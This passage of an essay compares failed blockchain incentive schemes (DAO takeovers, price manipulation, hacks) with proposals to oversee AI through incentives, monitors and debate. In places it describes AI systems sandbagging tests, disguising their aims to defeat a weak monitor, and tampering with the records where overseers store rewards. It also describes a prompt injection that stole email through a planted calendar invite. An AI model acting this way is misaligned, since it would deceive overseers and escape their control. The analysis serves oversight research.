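# What failed blockchain incentive schemes teach about overseeing AI with incentives

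## Blockchain incentive schemes and incentive-based AI oversight

A blockchain, such as Bitcoin or Ethereum, is a public record of transactions that many independent computers maintain without a central operator. Anyone can run one of these computers, anonymously or under a false name, so blockchain designers could not count on contracts, courts or reputation to keep operators honest. Instead, they wrote software that pays operators who follow its rules and, in many systems, takes a deposit from those who break them. This use of cryptography, rewards and penalties to make a system behave as intended without a trusted operator is called cryptoeconomics.

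Some researchers propose to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems honest by similar means. An AI system may come to know more than the people who check its work, and they could then no longer tell whether an answer is right just by reading it. Incentive-based oversight means any scheme that uses rewards, penalties, markets or contests, rather than trust in the AI, to keep it honest or obedient. Blockchains have run similar schemes in public and with real money since 2009, and participants have often found ways to profit by breaking them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, argued in 2016 that the two fields face the same problem. Few people have pursued the comparison at length since.

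### How blockchains pay and fine strangers

A digital coin is a string of data, so its owner can try to sign it over to two people at once, which can't be done with a metal coin or a banknote. Banks prevent this by checking every payment against their own books. *Bitcoin*, by the pseudonymous Nakamoto (2008), proposed a way to do without the bank. Users announce every payment publicly, and the computers on the network agree on a single order in which the payments took place. They group payments into blocks, and each block contains a digital fingerprint, or hash, of the block before it, so anyone who alters an old block must also rebuild all the later ones. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), compares the result to a bulletin board to which people can only add.

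Settling on one order of transactions takes some kind of vote, and votes among strangers on the internet are easy to rig. Nakamoto pointed out that if every internet address had one vote, anyone able to obtain many addresses would win. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many participants. Bitcoin therefore ties voting weight to computing power. To add a block, a computer must search by trial and error for a number that gives the block's hash a required run of leading zeros. The search takes many calculations, but anyone can check the result with one. The network treats the chain that took the most work to build as the true one.

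Bitcoin pays people to add blocks because they would not do such expensive work for strangers for free. Whoever adds a block receives newly created coins, called the block reward, and the fees that users attach to their transactions. Nakamoto calculated that an attacker with a tenth of the computing power has about a 0.02 percent chance of reversing a payment once six more blocks have been added after it. With three tenths of the power, the chance is still about 4 percent after ten blocks, and an attacker with more than half will always succeed eventually. Nakamoto argued that an attacker with a majority "ought to find it more profitable to play by the rules", since honest work would earn more new coins than everyone else received combined, while theft would reduce the value of the attacker's own holdings. Nothing in the software makes such an attacker follow the rules, so safety in this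 case depends on a guess about what attackers want.

Ethereum ties voting weight to money instead of machines. Its operators, called validators, each deposit a stake in the currency, ether. They can lose some or all of it if someone proves misconduct, a penalty called slashing. According to Ethereum's guide, *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, validators earn ether when they propose blocks and when their votes agree with the majority of other validators. For most missed votes, they lose as much as a timely vote would have earned. Slashing punishes more serious acts, such as signing two different blocks for the same time slot. A slashed validator with 32 ether at stake immediately loses 0.0078125 ether, or 1/4,096 of its stake, and begins a 36-day removal. Halfway through the removal, it receives a further penalty that grows with the total stake of everyone slashed in the preceding 36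 days. As a result, a validator that offends alone loses little, but a large group that offends together can lose its entire stake.

The slashable offences all leave conflicting signed messages, and any computer can check the signatures. Most of what people want a blockchain to do is harder to check. Ethereum also runs smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that hold funds and run exactly as written. A smart contract can pay out on a bet or insure a flight, but it can't access anything outside the chain, so it needs a component called an oracle to supply facts such as a price or an election result. In a common design, which Allen and colleagues describe, each server in a committee fetches the same fact independently and a program combines the answers. Dishonest members can't corrupt the result as long as they make up less than some fraction of the committee, such as a third. The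 committee can establish that a figure came from a certain weather website, but not that the figure is correct. In other oracles, people who hold a certain digital token vote on the fact, and those who vote with the majority are paid.

Long computations are very expensive to run on a blockchain because every validator has to repeat every transaction, so many systems run them elsewhere and post only the result. If someone contests the result, the two sides may enter a dispute game, in which they narrow their disagreement to one small step that a weak referee can judge. The referee is a smart contract, which can easily check one step but can't practically repeat the whole computation.

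Groups can also govern themselves through a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, in which smart contracts and votes run the treasury and the rules. Members usually have votes in proportion to the tokens they own. This resists Sybil attacks, since a member gains no votes by splitting tokens among many names, but it also lets someone buy control by buying enough tokens.

Accounts of blockchain failures often mention maximal extractable value (MEV) and flash loans. MEV is the profit available to whoever chooses which transactions enter a block and in what order. For instance, someone who sees a large purchase coming can gain by buying ahead of it. A flash loan is a loan without collateral that the borrower must take and repay within a single transaction. If the repayment fails, the whole transaction is undone, including the loan, so lenders can offer enormous sums to strangers who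 have almost no money.

### Mechanisms, equilibria and incentive compatibility

In economics, a mechanism is a set of rules that determines what participants may do and what each earns or loses as a result. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only their own strategy. A mechanism is incentive compatible if, under its assumptions, each participant does best by following its rules.

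Suppose an oracle has to report whether it rained in New York yesterday, and it did rain. Three token holders vote. Each voter in the majority gains one coin, and a voter in the minority loses one. The table shows one voter's payoff, depending on how the other two vote.

| | The other two vote "rain" | The other two vote "dry" |
|---|---|---|
| Votes "rain" (true) | +1 | −1 |
| Votes "dry" (false) | −1 | +1 |

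A voter who expects the others to tell the truth does best by telling the truth, so three honest votes form an equilibrium, and the mechanism is incentive compatible if everyone expects honesty from the others. But three false votes also form an equilibrium, because a voter who expects the others to vote "dry" does best by voting "dry". Incentive compatibility also requires that nobody outside the mechanism pays the voters, because a bribe can make lying more profitable without changing the rules. If a gambler who has bet on dry weather offers three coins for each "dry" vote, a voter who lies while the other two stay honest loses one coin but collects three, for a net gain of two, while an honest vote would have earned one.

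Dominance is a stronger property that would rule out the false equilibrium. A strategy is dominant if it gives the highest payoff whatever the others do, and neither row of the table meets that test. The strength of a proof about an incentive scheme often depends on which of the two properties it establishes, and under which assumptions.

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, adapt this vocabulary to AI. The voter in the example only reports, but an AI agent also acts, for example by writing code, placing trades and managing inboxes. Its designer doesn't know what it prefers or everything it can do. Bergemann and colleagues therefore require rules that make it best for the agent to report its preferences and abilities honestly and to do as the mechanism recommends. The rules must also deter an agent that plans to misreport and then disobey. The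 theory doesn't require an AI to have desires in the human sense, only choices coherent and stable enough that one can describe it as if it were maximizing something. The reward can be a score that shapes the model during training or, more crudely, the set of actions the designer permits.

### Proposals for overseeing AI with incentives

The wider research problem is called scalable oversight, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) defines as supervising AI systems that are more intelligent than humans. Incentives are one approach that has drawn government interest. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* calls for incentives and mechanisms that steer strategic AI agents towards desirable equilibria.

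In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training the systems on a zero-sum contest, so that each has a reason to expose the other's errors. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a version of the contest with stronger, dominant-strategy guarantees.

Peer prediction is a method for cases where nobody can check the truth. It rewards each respondent according to how well its answer fits the answers of others. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) develops a version for language models, in which a model earns a high score if its answer helps a separate and possibly much weaker model predict other models' answers. The score can serve as a reward in training.

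Another idea is an open market of models checked by a human jury. The head of the Ethereum Foundation's programme on AI and public goods explains it in *Distilled Human Judgment* with the example of a teacher who has 1,000 assignments to grade and time for only 100. Many models grade all 1,000 without knowing which ones the teacher has graded, and the model that comes closest to the teacher's grades sets the grades for the other 900. A pilot applied the method to about 4,300 open-source software projects that Ethereum depends on. Between 50 and 70 jurors compared a small share of the projects, competing models assigned credit to all of them, and the organizers set aside $30,000 for whoever submitted the most accurate models.

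Deposits and insurance for AI agents are the closest equivalents to a blockchain's stake. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a company offering an AI agent make specific promises about it, such as that it will email only people on an approved list, and lock up money in a smart contract behind each promise. A user who believes the agent has broken a promise files a claim, and if an independent verifier finds the violation in the agent's activity log, the contract pays the user. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents eventually post their own cryptocurrency as collateral for the damage they do, alongside conventional liability insurance.

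These proposals direct their incentives at different parties. Debate and peer prediction reward the model itself, through training. In the market, the person who built the model wins the prize, and under the scheme of Hua and colleagues, the company behind the agent can lose its deposit.

### Buterin's comparison

By July 2016, when Buterin published his essay, a few people with an established interest in AI and the long-term future had begun to look at blockchains. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had proposed studying them as a way to solve global coordination problems, and the cryptographer Ralph Merkle had taken an interest in the governance of DAOs. Buterin argued that people in both fields want to use a very simple system, inflexible once built, to regulate a complex and very smart one whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. He therefore saw the shared interest as more than computer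 enthusiasts moving from one fashionable topic to the next.

For AI, his main example was writing an objective. A superintelligent machine told to cure cancer might conclude that the surest way is to kill everyone, and if its designers forbid killing, it might freeze everyone instead. In each case the machine satisfies the objective as written but defeats its purpose. For blockchains, he pointed to the validators, who are people and firms free to make any deals with one another, while the algorithm that is supposed to control their behavior is short and fixed. He could also cite a recent failure, in which an attacker had drained money from The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, the month before. The program ran as written, but its programmers had intended the function the attacker used to let members split off from the fund.

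Buterin compared cryptoeconomics with AI safety in terms of IQ. In cryptoeconomics, a protocol with an IQ of 5 tries to control users with an IQ of 150. In AI safety, people with an IQ of 150 will be trying to control agents with an IQ of 6,000. The numbers are rhetorical, and he granted that the two problems are different. But if the comparison holds, every blockchain is a small test of whether a less intelligent overseer can control more intelligent agents, and each field can borrow the other's defences, several of which he recommended.

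He wrote when this record was just beginning, and The DAO was his main example of failure. The ten years of incidents and repairs since then leave room for three positions. The first is that incentives can hold an agent smarter than its overseer, because an overseer who gets the payoffs right does not have to match the agent's understanding. The second is that the record is a warning: if people of ordinary intelligence keep finding profitable ways around fixed rules, a far more capable AI should be expected to find more of them. The third is that blockchains are a poor guide either way, because the settings differ in ways that matter. One difference, which the UK AI Security Institute notes in contrasting AI with most economic models, is that further training can change what an AI is trying to achieve.

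## The case that incentives can hold an agent smarter than its overseer

An auctioneer can raise money without knowing how the human brain makes choices. Bergemann and colleagues use this comparison to explain why they study what AI systems respond to rather than how they work inside. Others who expect incentives to constrain a more capable agent reason similarly. On this view, an overseer needs sound payoffs and a few facts it can check reliably.

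### Blockchains that have held

Bitcoin has run since January 2009. It made up 54.8 percent of the cryptocurrency market on December 6, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Gains 11.83% as Crypto Market Value Climbs to $1.71 Trillion* (2026), so it was worth about $940 billion. Ethereum has run since July 2015 and has relied on stakes since September 2022. Its validators had 36.9 million ether at stake in February 2026, about 30 percent of the supply, according to The Defiant's *Ethereum Staking Breaks New Highs as Price Slumps*. At the December price of $1,433, that much ether is worth about $53 billion.

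No one is known to have reversed confirmed Bitcoin payments by gathering most of the network's computing power, or to have reversed blocks that Ethereum's validators had voted to make final. Bitcoin's operators twice abandoned runs of recent blocks, in August 2010 after someone used a bug to create billions of coins, and in March 2013 after two versions of the software applied different rules about which blocks were valid. People had to step in both times, but the code caused the problems, not the payoffs. Allen and colleagues add that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, while some other blockchains have had several.

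How these rules work matters more for oversight than the sums involved. Finding a valid Bitcoin block takes trial and error, so a brilliant attacker needs as many tries, on average, as a dull one with the same machine. A validator that signs two blocks for the same slot can't argue away the evidence. In both cases, the rule makes the outcome depend on resources rather than intelligence, and a very simple overseer can judge it.

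But the $940 billion overstates what the incentives protect. Even an attacker with most of the computing power can't spend other people's coins, because that takes the owners' digital signatures. As Nakamoto pointed out, such an attacker could only take back payments it had recently made itself. The incentives therefore protect the order of payments, and they work only where an attack is expensive. In 2019 and 2020, attackers reversed payments on Ethereum Classic, a much smaller chain that used the same kind of rule, where a majority of the computing power cost far less.

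A clever enough agent might also attack the cryptography. In early December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that advances in AI could affect the cryptography beneath digital infrastructure, and urged a faster move to methods that quantum computers could not break. *Bitcoin tumbles to $51,000 after Anthropic and tech giants back NSA call* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported that Bitcoin fell more than 8 percent the next day, to about $51,000. *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (Inquisitr, 2026) reported that US agencies said the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Nobody had found a fault in Bitcoin's incentives, but a simple referee can hold a smarter agent only as long as the agent can't forge the evidence the referee checks. A fall in price also weakens the incentives directly, since block rewards and stakes consist of the coins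 that lost value.

### Simple rules with AI models as the players

In his February 2025 essay, *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*, Buterin proposed keeping the rules of a mechanism simple and letting AI models be the players. He relied on the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. When it is, people can supply a few careful judgments while machines do most of the work, even if the machines are far more capable than they are.

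One version of this is distilled human judgement, the method behind the example of the teacher with 1,000 assignments. When the task is to divide credit among thousands of software projects, it works as follows:

1. Anyone may submit a complete set of answers, giving every project a share of the credit. The answers can come from an AI model, a person or both together.
2. Human jurors judge a small sample. A juror might decide, for example, that project A deserves three times as much credit as project B.
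3. A program compares each model's answers with the jurors' and penalizes the differences.
4. The program finds the blend of models with the smallest total penalty, and that blend sets the credit for all the projects, including those that no juror looked at.

If a juror estimates the ratio between two projects as *r* and a model estimates it as *m*, the model's penalty is (ln *m* − ln *r*)². Because the rule uses logarithms, a model gets the same penalty, about 0.48, for doubling the juror's ratio as for halving it. Squaring penalizes large errors heavily, so a model that is wrong by a factor of ten gets a penalty of about 5.3, eleven times as large.

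In a toy run with two models, the procedure gave them weights of 0.199 and 0.801. If the model with the smaller weight estimates that A deserves ten times as much as B, and the other estimates twice as much, the program averages the logarithms of those ratios using the weights and gets a combined estimate of about 2.75 times. A model that is worse on its own can still receive some weight if its errors tend to offset the other's. Its author therefore has a reason to submit it, and nobody has to decide in advance which model to trust.

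Seven months later Buterin explained why he would not put one AI in charge. Eito Miyamura, the founder of EdisonWatch, had just shown that an attacker could steal private email through ChatGPT by sending the victim a calendar invitation that contained instructions for the chatbot. When the victim asked ChatGPT to check the calendar, it read the instructions and could carry them out. Buterin replied that if an AI handed out funding, people would plant a jailbreak (text that gets a model to ignore its instructions) and a demand for all the money wherever they could. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* reports that he preferred the open market of models with a human jury. Different models would be running at any time, and both their authors and outside observers would have a financial reason to find and fix such tricks quickly.

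This fits the scoring rule, because a model that obeys a planted demand will give some project an absurd share, and the squared penalty will be very large if the jury samples that project. The people who planted the text would therefore have to fool many models and the jury as well.

Sreeram Kannan, the founder of the Ethereum project EigenLayer, had two objections. He expected developers to solve jailbreaks fairly quickly, which would remove much of the reason for avoiding a single AI. He also doubted that markets could decide what to fund, because these markets pay out according to a later fact, and there may never be a correct answer to which project most deserves money. Distilled human judgement partly avoids the second objection, since it pays models for predicting what the jury would say now. But it treats the jury's judgement as the truth, so if jurors share a prejudice, the winning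 blend will reproduce it across thousands of projects.

A more serious limit of the teacher example is that the teacher could grade any of the 1,000 assignments and lacks only the time. The method makes good use of scarce human attention, but the overseer must still be able to judge each sampled answer correctly. If an AI is so advanced that people can't tell whether even one of its answers is right, a larger jury won't help. The position then needs an argument about agents whose work nobody can check directly.

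### Agents with hidden goals and hidden abilities

Bergemann and colleagues offer such an argument. They give each agent a type, which is a complete description of its preferences, abilities and knowledge. When there are several agents, an agent's type also includes its beliefs about the others. The designer knows which types are possible but not which type each agent has.

An AI agent can hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, but it can't pass a test that is beyond its ability. Under this restriction, Bergemann and colleagues prove a revelation principle: a simple scheme in which the agent does best by being honest and obedient can achieve any outcome that an elaborate scheme can achieve in equilibrium. This makes the designer's job easier, because they only need to search among the simple schemes.

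How much this helps depends on whether ability and bad aims go together. In the paper's example, a model takes tests, and the designer then decides which actions to permit. If more capable models are also less biased, the designer can do as well as if it knew everything. Capable models show what they can do because they get wider permissions for it, and the weaker, more biased ones can't imitate them. But if more capable models are more biased, a dangerous model can pass for a harmless weak one. The designer then can't do better than giving every model the same fixed permissions, so testing doesn't help. People who worry about a very capable and badly misaligned AI have this second case in mind.

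With two or more agents the results are stronger, because the designer can use each agent's report to check the others. The paper illustrates this with a small example in which the world is equally likely to be in a high or a low state. The human wants both agents to take the action, high or low, that matches the state, but each agent prefers the high action in either state. In the high state both agents receive a private signal H. In the low state one of them, chosen at random, receives H and the other receives L.

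The designer asks each agent for its signal. If both report H, the designer tells them to take the high action, and otherwise the low one. Without a reward, an agent with signal L would lie, because it knows that the other has H and that two reports of H will produce the high action. The designer prevents this with a reward that scores each agent's report against the other's, subtracts whatever the agent gains from the high action, and imposes an unlimited penalty if either agent disobeys.

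The scores are based on what an honest agent would expect. An agent with signal H thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other agent also has H, while an agent with L is certain that the other has H. A standard formula, the quadratic scoring rule, turns these beliefs into the following scores.

| An agent's own report | The other agent reports H | The other agent reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
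| L | 1 | −1 |

An agent that received H and expects the other to be honest scores an average of 5/9 if it reports H (2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9) and 1/3 if it reports L (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1)). An agent that received L knows the other will report H, so it scores 1 for the truth and 7/9 for a lie. Honesty is better by 2/9 in both cases. Once the agents are honest, the designer can work out the state without observing it, and the human gets the right action every time.

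Bergemann and colleagues prove that the same method works for any group of two or more agents and for any behaviour they are physically capable of. The guarantee has demanding conditions. The designer must know every possible type and what each type believes about the others. No two types of the same agent may hold identical beliefs, because the scores separate types by their beliefs. Rewards and penalties must also have no upper limit.

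The last two conditions are linked. The advantage of honesty is proportional to the squared distance between the beliefs of the honest type and those of the type it might imitate. To outweigh a given temptation, the designer has to multiply the scores by the temptation divided by that squared distance. In the example, the squared distance is 2/9, so a multiplier of 4.5 times the temptation is enough. But if one type puts the chance that the other agent has H at 50 percent and another type puts it at 51 percent, the squared distance is only 0.0002, and the multiplier rises to 5,000 times the temptation. A blockchain could never collect deposits that large. Bergemann and colleagues answer that an AI's reward can be just a number, so raising it need not cost any money. That does not settle whether larger numbers would deter a real model as they do in the proof.

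The proof also shows only that honesty is an equilibrium, not that it is the only one. In the example, suppose one agent reports H and the other reports L, whatever they see. Neither can do better by switching. Against a report of L, H scores 1/9 and L scores −1. Against a report of H, L scores 1 and H scores 7/9. The reports then contain no information, and both agents always take the low action, which is right half the time. Bergemann and colleagues treat the result as a benchmark and leave ruling out bad equilibria and collusion to later work. In their experiments with language models, Qiu and colleagues relax a different condition, that the designer must know the agents' beliefs.

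Another of the paper's schemes does have a single equilibrium. Two agents see the true state, which is a number, and each has to choose an action equal to it, but their biases pull in opposite directions. The designer doesn't know either bias but knows the curve that links them, so it could work out one from the other. It pays both agents according to the gap between their actions, which reveals the biases and lets the rewards cancel them. If one agent would overshoot by 1 and the other would undershoot by 1, their squared errors add up to 2 without the scheme. With one setting of the rewards, each agent misses by only 0.1, for a total of 0.02, and the designer can make the error as small as it likes. The scheme doesn't work as designed if the biases aren't linked by a known curve, and Bergemann and colleagues say that how best to couple the rewards in that case is an open problem.

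### A weak monitor over a strong actor

The paper's last example comes closest to overseeing a smarter agent. A strong actor sees a number between 0 and 1 and chooses an action. The human wants the action to equal that number, but the actor has a bias that makes it aim too high or too low by a fixed amount. A weak monitor can't see the number or do the task, but it knows the actor's bias, perhaps from reading the reasoning the actor writes before it acts. The monitor may have its own bias.

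The human has to decide how much power to give this monitor. The human could let the monitor either approve the actor or replace it with a fixed action of one half. The human could also let the monitor choose which actions to permit, or let it set the actor's rewards freely. Finally, the human could design a menu of reward schedules in advance and require the monitor to choose from it. The table applies the paper's formulas to a monitor with a bias of 0.1 and gives the human's average loss, measured as the squared distance between the action and the true number.

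| What the monitor may do | Loss if the actor's bias is 0.3 | Loss if the actor is unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject the actor | 0.090 | 0 |
| Choose which actions to permit | 0.063 | 0.003 |
| Set any reward | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Choose from the designed menu | 0 | 0 |

Giving the monitor more power helps when the actor is badly biased but hurts when the actor is sound, because a monitor that sets the rewards freely steers the actor towards its own preference. The menu avoids this trade-off. Each schedule exactly cancels one possible bias, so if the monitor picks the schedule that matches the actor, the actor chooses what the human wants. If the monitor picks a different schedule to move the result towards its own preference, the actor will sometimes prefer an extreme action, such as 1.8 when the right answer is never above 1. The monitor would lose far more from those extremes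 than it could gain from moving the result, so it picks the matching schedule. The human only needs to know an upper limit on the monitor's bias.

In the purest form of this position, a human who knows neither the answer nor the actor's aims still gets exactly the right action, even with a monitor that is weaker than the actor and slightly untrustworthy. Instead of understanding the task, the overseer needs to know one thing about the agent.

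That knowledge has to be accurate, though. Suppose an honest monitor reads the actor's bias as 0.25 when it is 0.3, and the menu has a schedule for 0.25. The actor then takes the extreme action 5 percent of the time, and the average loss rises from zero to about 0.036. If the monitor had made the same mistake while setting rewards freely, the loss would have been about 0.023. The threat that keeps a self-interested monitor honest therefore increases the human's loss when an honest monitor makes this mistake. The difficulty shifts from checking the agent's work to reading its aims, and an agent that could disguise its aims would defeat the scheme.

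Bergemann and colleagues note that their framework is static, meaning the designer does not revise the rules in response to what the agents do. The economics newsletter Knowledge Problem, whose author has worked on electricity markets, proposes combining their theory with systems that correct themselves. It describes a year-long trial of a real-time electricity market with more than a hundred households on the Olympic Peninsula in Washington State. In this kind of market, devices such as thermostats and water heaters bid for power, and the price is updated every few minutes. When demand is too high, the price rises and some devices cut back. The market kept demand within the limit of the local power line, even though that limit varied between 500 and 1,500 kilowatts. Households on real-time prices saved 27 percent on their bills and reduced peak demand by 15 to 17 percent.

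The trial supports the idea that prices can manage what an overseer doesn't understand, because no central operator had to know what each household wanted. It also shows that feedback can keep cooperative devices within a physical limit. But thermostats don't study the rules to find loopholes, so the trial doesn't show that feedback can constrain an agent that does.

### Agents that take rules literally

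The arguments so far would apply to any self-interested participant. Allen and colleagues add a reason to think that such mechanisms may suit AI agents particularly well: AI agents respond less than people do to unwritten rules and to the threat of a lawsuit or a bad reputation. A human lawyer doesn't need special training to know that made-up citations will ruin a good argument, but an AI lawyer may. Ordinary contracts can leave much unsaid because the parties share unwritten rules and a court can settle what the contract left out.

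Blockchain designers have faced much the same problem with anonymous operators. Allen and colleagues conclude that AI agents and blockchains both do better where the rules are "well-specified and taken literally", and where participants produce good results by pursuing their own objectives within those rules. For example, an agent could supply a certificate from secure hardware showing that it had run certain software, where people would rely on a promise. The rules could also set explicit penalties for bad behaviour instead of relying on the fear of disgrace, as people would. They also suggest capping an agent's spending and automatically suspending the agent when its spending suddenly changes. They consider reputation too slow, since an agent earns a bad one only after it has done harm.

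Greater ability might even help the overseer. A person may break a rule out of spite or carelessness, or keep it out of pride, and such behavior is hard to predict from payoffs. Bergemann and colleagues cite evidence that language models choose more consistently between pairs of options as they get larger, which their theory requires. They expect commercial pressure to strengthen this trend, though they note that the preferences researchers measure can depend on the wording of the prompt. If the trend continues, more capable agents would be easier to steer with payoffs.

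But an agent that takes rules literally is safe only if the rules are right. The machine in Buterin's 2016 essay that cured cancer by killing everyone also followed its instructions literally. Allen and colleagues don't claim to have the right rules yet. They list as an open research question which properties strict rules could guarantee in an economy of AI agents.

Different AI models tend to fail in similar ways, and a jailbreak that works on one often works on others. This is a problem for Buterin's market of models, which protects against a fooled model by shifting weight to models that were not fooled. If the same planted text fools them all, the jury may still notice the error in its sample, but there will be no better model to take over.

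## The case that the record is a warning

Buterin's comparison also supports the gloomier view that incentives are a poor way to control an agent far more intelligent than the people who designed them.

A proof that a mechanism is incentive compatible holds only under the designer's assumptions about what participants can do and what they want, but participants can look for profit outside those assumptions. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (Hu and Ruan, 2026) describes realistic attackers as adaptive. These attackers watch how much money is in a market and when prices are due to update, then choose the cheapest attack available at that moment. A protocol can be safe under the conditions its designers checked and still fail when several unusual conditions coincide.

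Defenders have to close every profitable loophole because an attacker needs only one. If each attempt on a scheme has an independent 1 percent chance of success, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of a hundred attempts will succeed. An AI system could make far more attempts than a person.

Buterin's IQ of 5 for a protocol leaves out the thinking its designers did beforehand. The contest on a blockchain is between designers and traders of about equal intelligence, and the traders sometimes win. People overseeing an advanced AI might have to write rules for an agent that can think of strategies no human would, though they could use AI themselves to look for loopholes before relying on the rules.

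### How the money was lost

Basis Desk's *Crypto Hacks Reach $8.7B in 2026, Outpacing Revenue* (2026) reports that the investment firm ARK put losses to hacks in 2026 at $8.7 billion by early November, more than the $5.6 billion ARK expected blockchain protocols to earn in the whole year. But most of these losses had nothing to do with badly designed incentives.

Some thieves steal the secret keys that control funds, or take over a machine that can move the funds. Others exploit code that does something its developers didn't intend, as in The DAO. Only incentive failures, in which the code runs as intended but still rewards someone for the wrong act, test whether payoffs can control a clever participant.

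In October 2026, in the largest theft on record, thieves took about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in roughly 20 minutes. They may have compromised an engineer's laptop to gain access to the company's systems and submitted withdrawals from inside them, according to Martin (2026), in *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds*. Binance found no evidence that its private keys had leaked, and it froze about $3 billion of the money within a day. This theft accounts for almost three quarters of ARK's total.

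The pattern was similar before the Binance theft. The analytics firm TRM Labs counted $2.87 billion stolen in nearly 150 hacks in 2025, just over half of it from the exchange Bybit (*TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record*). Attacks on keys, wallets and access controls took $2.2 billion, or 76 percent, according to TodayOnChain's summary of the firm's findings. The security firm Hacken counted $4 billion that year because it included phishing, in which thieves trick people into giving up their funds or passwords. Phishing and access failures together made up 77 percent of Hacken's total.

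TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* reports that 207 hacks took $972 million in the first half of 2026. Stolen access again accounted for about 76 percent of the money but only 15 percent of the incidents. Another firm, Blockaid, put the share of the money at 74 percent, according to Unchained's *Crypto lost $1.1 billion across 212 exploits in H1 2026*.

These firms' totals don't divide the remaining quarter between faulty code and incentive failures. *Price is Only the Symptom* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes nearest to counting incentive failures. It covers 276 attacks, from October 2020 to March 2026, in which someone exploited a price or another financial figure that a program relied on. The attacks cost $524 million in total, about a twelfth of what thieves took from Binance in 20 minutes.

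Wu and colleagues also list the ten most costly of these attacks since the start of 2025. Seven of them happened in 2025 and together cost about $55 million, or 2 percent of TRM's total for that year. On these figures, stolen access accounted for about 76 percent of the money lost in 2025, faulty code for about 22 percent, and incentive failures for about 2 percent.

This is only a rough estimate, because it combines counts that use different definitions. Some of the attacks Wu and colleagues collected exploited plain coding errors, so 2 percent may be too high. But their categories don't cover attacks on votes, and totals for hacks generally leave out profits that the rules allow, such as most MEV.

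The thefts of access also support the warning. Whoever robbed Binance could make the company's own machines send the money, so they didn't need to find a flaw in anyone's payoffs. An AI agent that could get into the computer where its overseer records rewards could likewise enter rewards it hadn't earned, however the overseer had set them. Preventing this requires computer security, which an incentive scheme depends on but can't provide.

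### Takeovers by vote

Incentive failures make up a much larger share of incidents than of the value lost. Wu and colleagues drew 177 of their attacks from a public list of 754 blockchain security incidents, so nearly a quarter of the listed incidents were of this kind. DAOs add further cases, because anyone who wins a vote can take over a DAO's treasury.

Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, collected every incident involving a DAO that they could find on the web or learn about from experts. They found 28 and sorted the methods into four categories:

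- In 14 incidents, someone used a large holding of tokens, whether bought, borrowed or already owned, to control a vote.
- Nine incidents involved human behaviour or the websites through which people vote.
- Nine involved flaws in code or in a connected protocol.
- Four involved bribery, meaning payment for votes.

The numbers add up to 36 because eight incidents combined methods. Feichtinger and colleagues call the spread across methods fairly even, although half the incidents involved control of tokens and only one in seven involved bribery.

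A token-control attack can succeed even when the software works as designed. The attacker holds enough tokens to win the vote, and the program counts the votes correctly and carries out the result. This happened when an attacker took over the Beanstalk project in 2022. Other attackers rely on people not paying attention. Someone bought a large number of tokens in Synthetify's DAO, which had been inactive since December 2022. Over two months the buyer posted more than 20 meaningless proposals, and nobody else voted on any of them. The buyer then passed a proposal with hidden code that handed over the funds.

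Not all 28 incidents were thefts. For almost four months in 2021, a bug in the voting website Tally recorded votes against proposals as votes in favour. Feichtinger and colleagues found no evidence that the bug significantly affected any result.

Projects pay auditors to find flaws before attackers do, but the auditors looked mostly at code. Almost all the critical flaws they reported were in code or connected protocols. The sample of such reports was small, but audits that found no critical flaws also focused on code. An auditor who checks only that a program follows its specification will approve a voting rule that lets anyone buy control of the treasury.

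Feichtinger and colleagues also measured how exposed 26 DAOs were. On average, only 5 percent of all tokens took part in recent votes, so an attacker might need only a small share to win. Many of these DAOs count only votes that members have assigned to a representative, or to themselves, before voting starts. A buyer could not have found enough tokens on the two largest decentralized exchanges to match the assigned votes in any of those DAOs. Feichtinger and colleagues warn that this comparison understates the danger, since buyers can also use other exchanges.

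The likely profit was also smaller than it first appeared. Treasuries were often worth more than the assigned votes, but much of their value was in each DAO's own tokens, which would probably fall in price after an attack. Excluding those tokens, few treasuries were worth more than the votes.

### Programs that relied on the wrong figure

EGD Finance, a project that paid rewards in its own token, used the token's current price in a trading pool to calculate how many tokens to pay. A reward worth $100 would be 100 tokens at a price of $1, but 10,000 tokens at a price of one cent. An attacker used a flash loan to briefly lower the price and collected far too many tokens. The program's arithmetic was correct, but its designers had assumed that the pool price would reflect what the token was worth.

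People usually call this price manipulation. Wu and colleagues treat it as one form of a wider problem, economic-state manipulation, in which someone gets a program to act on a financial figure or record that is no longer sound. They compared the 276 attacks with 91 flaws of the same kind reported on Code4rena, a site where auditors compete to find faults. They sorted all 367 cases into four categories, with eleven subcategories.

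| What went wrong | Attacks | Audit findings |
|---|---|---|
| The program trusted a price that was easy to move, wrongly calculated or out of date | 93 (34%) | 39 (43%) |
| The program's internal accounts misstated what users owned or owed | 54 (20%) | 31 (34%) |
| Someone could improperly change the balances or ownership records of a trading pool | 101 (37%) | 5 (5%) |
| The program acted without an effective limit, or before its figures were up to date | 28 (10%) | 16 (18%) |

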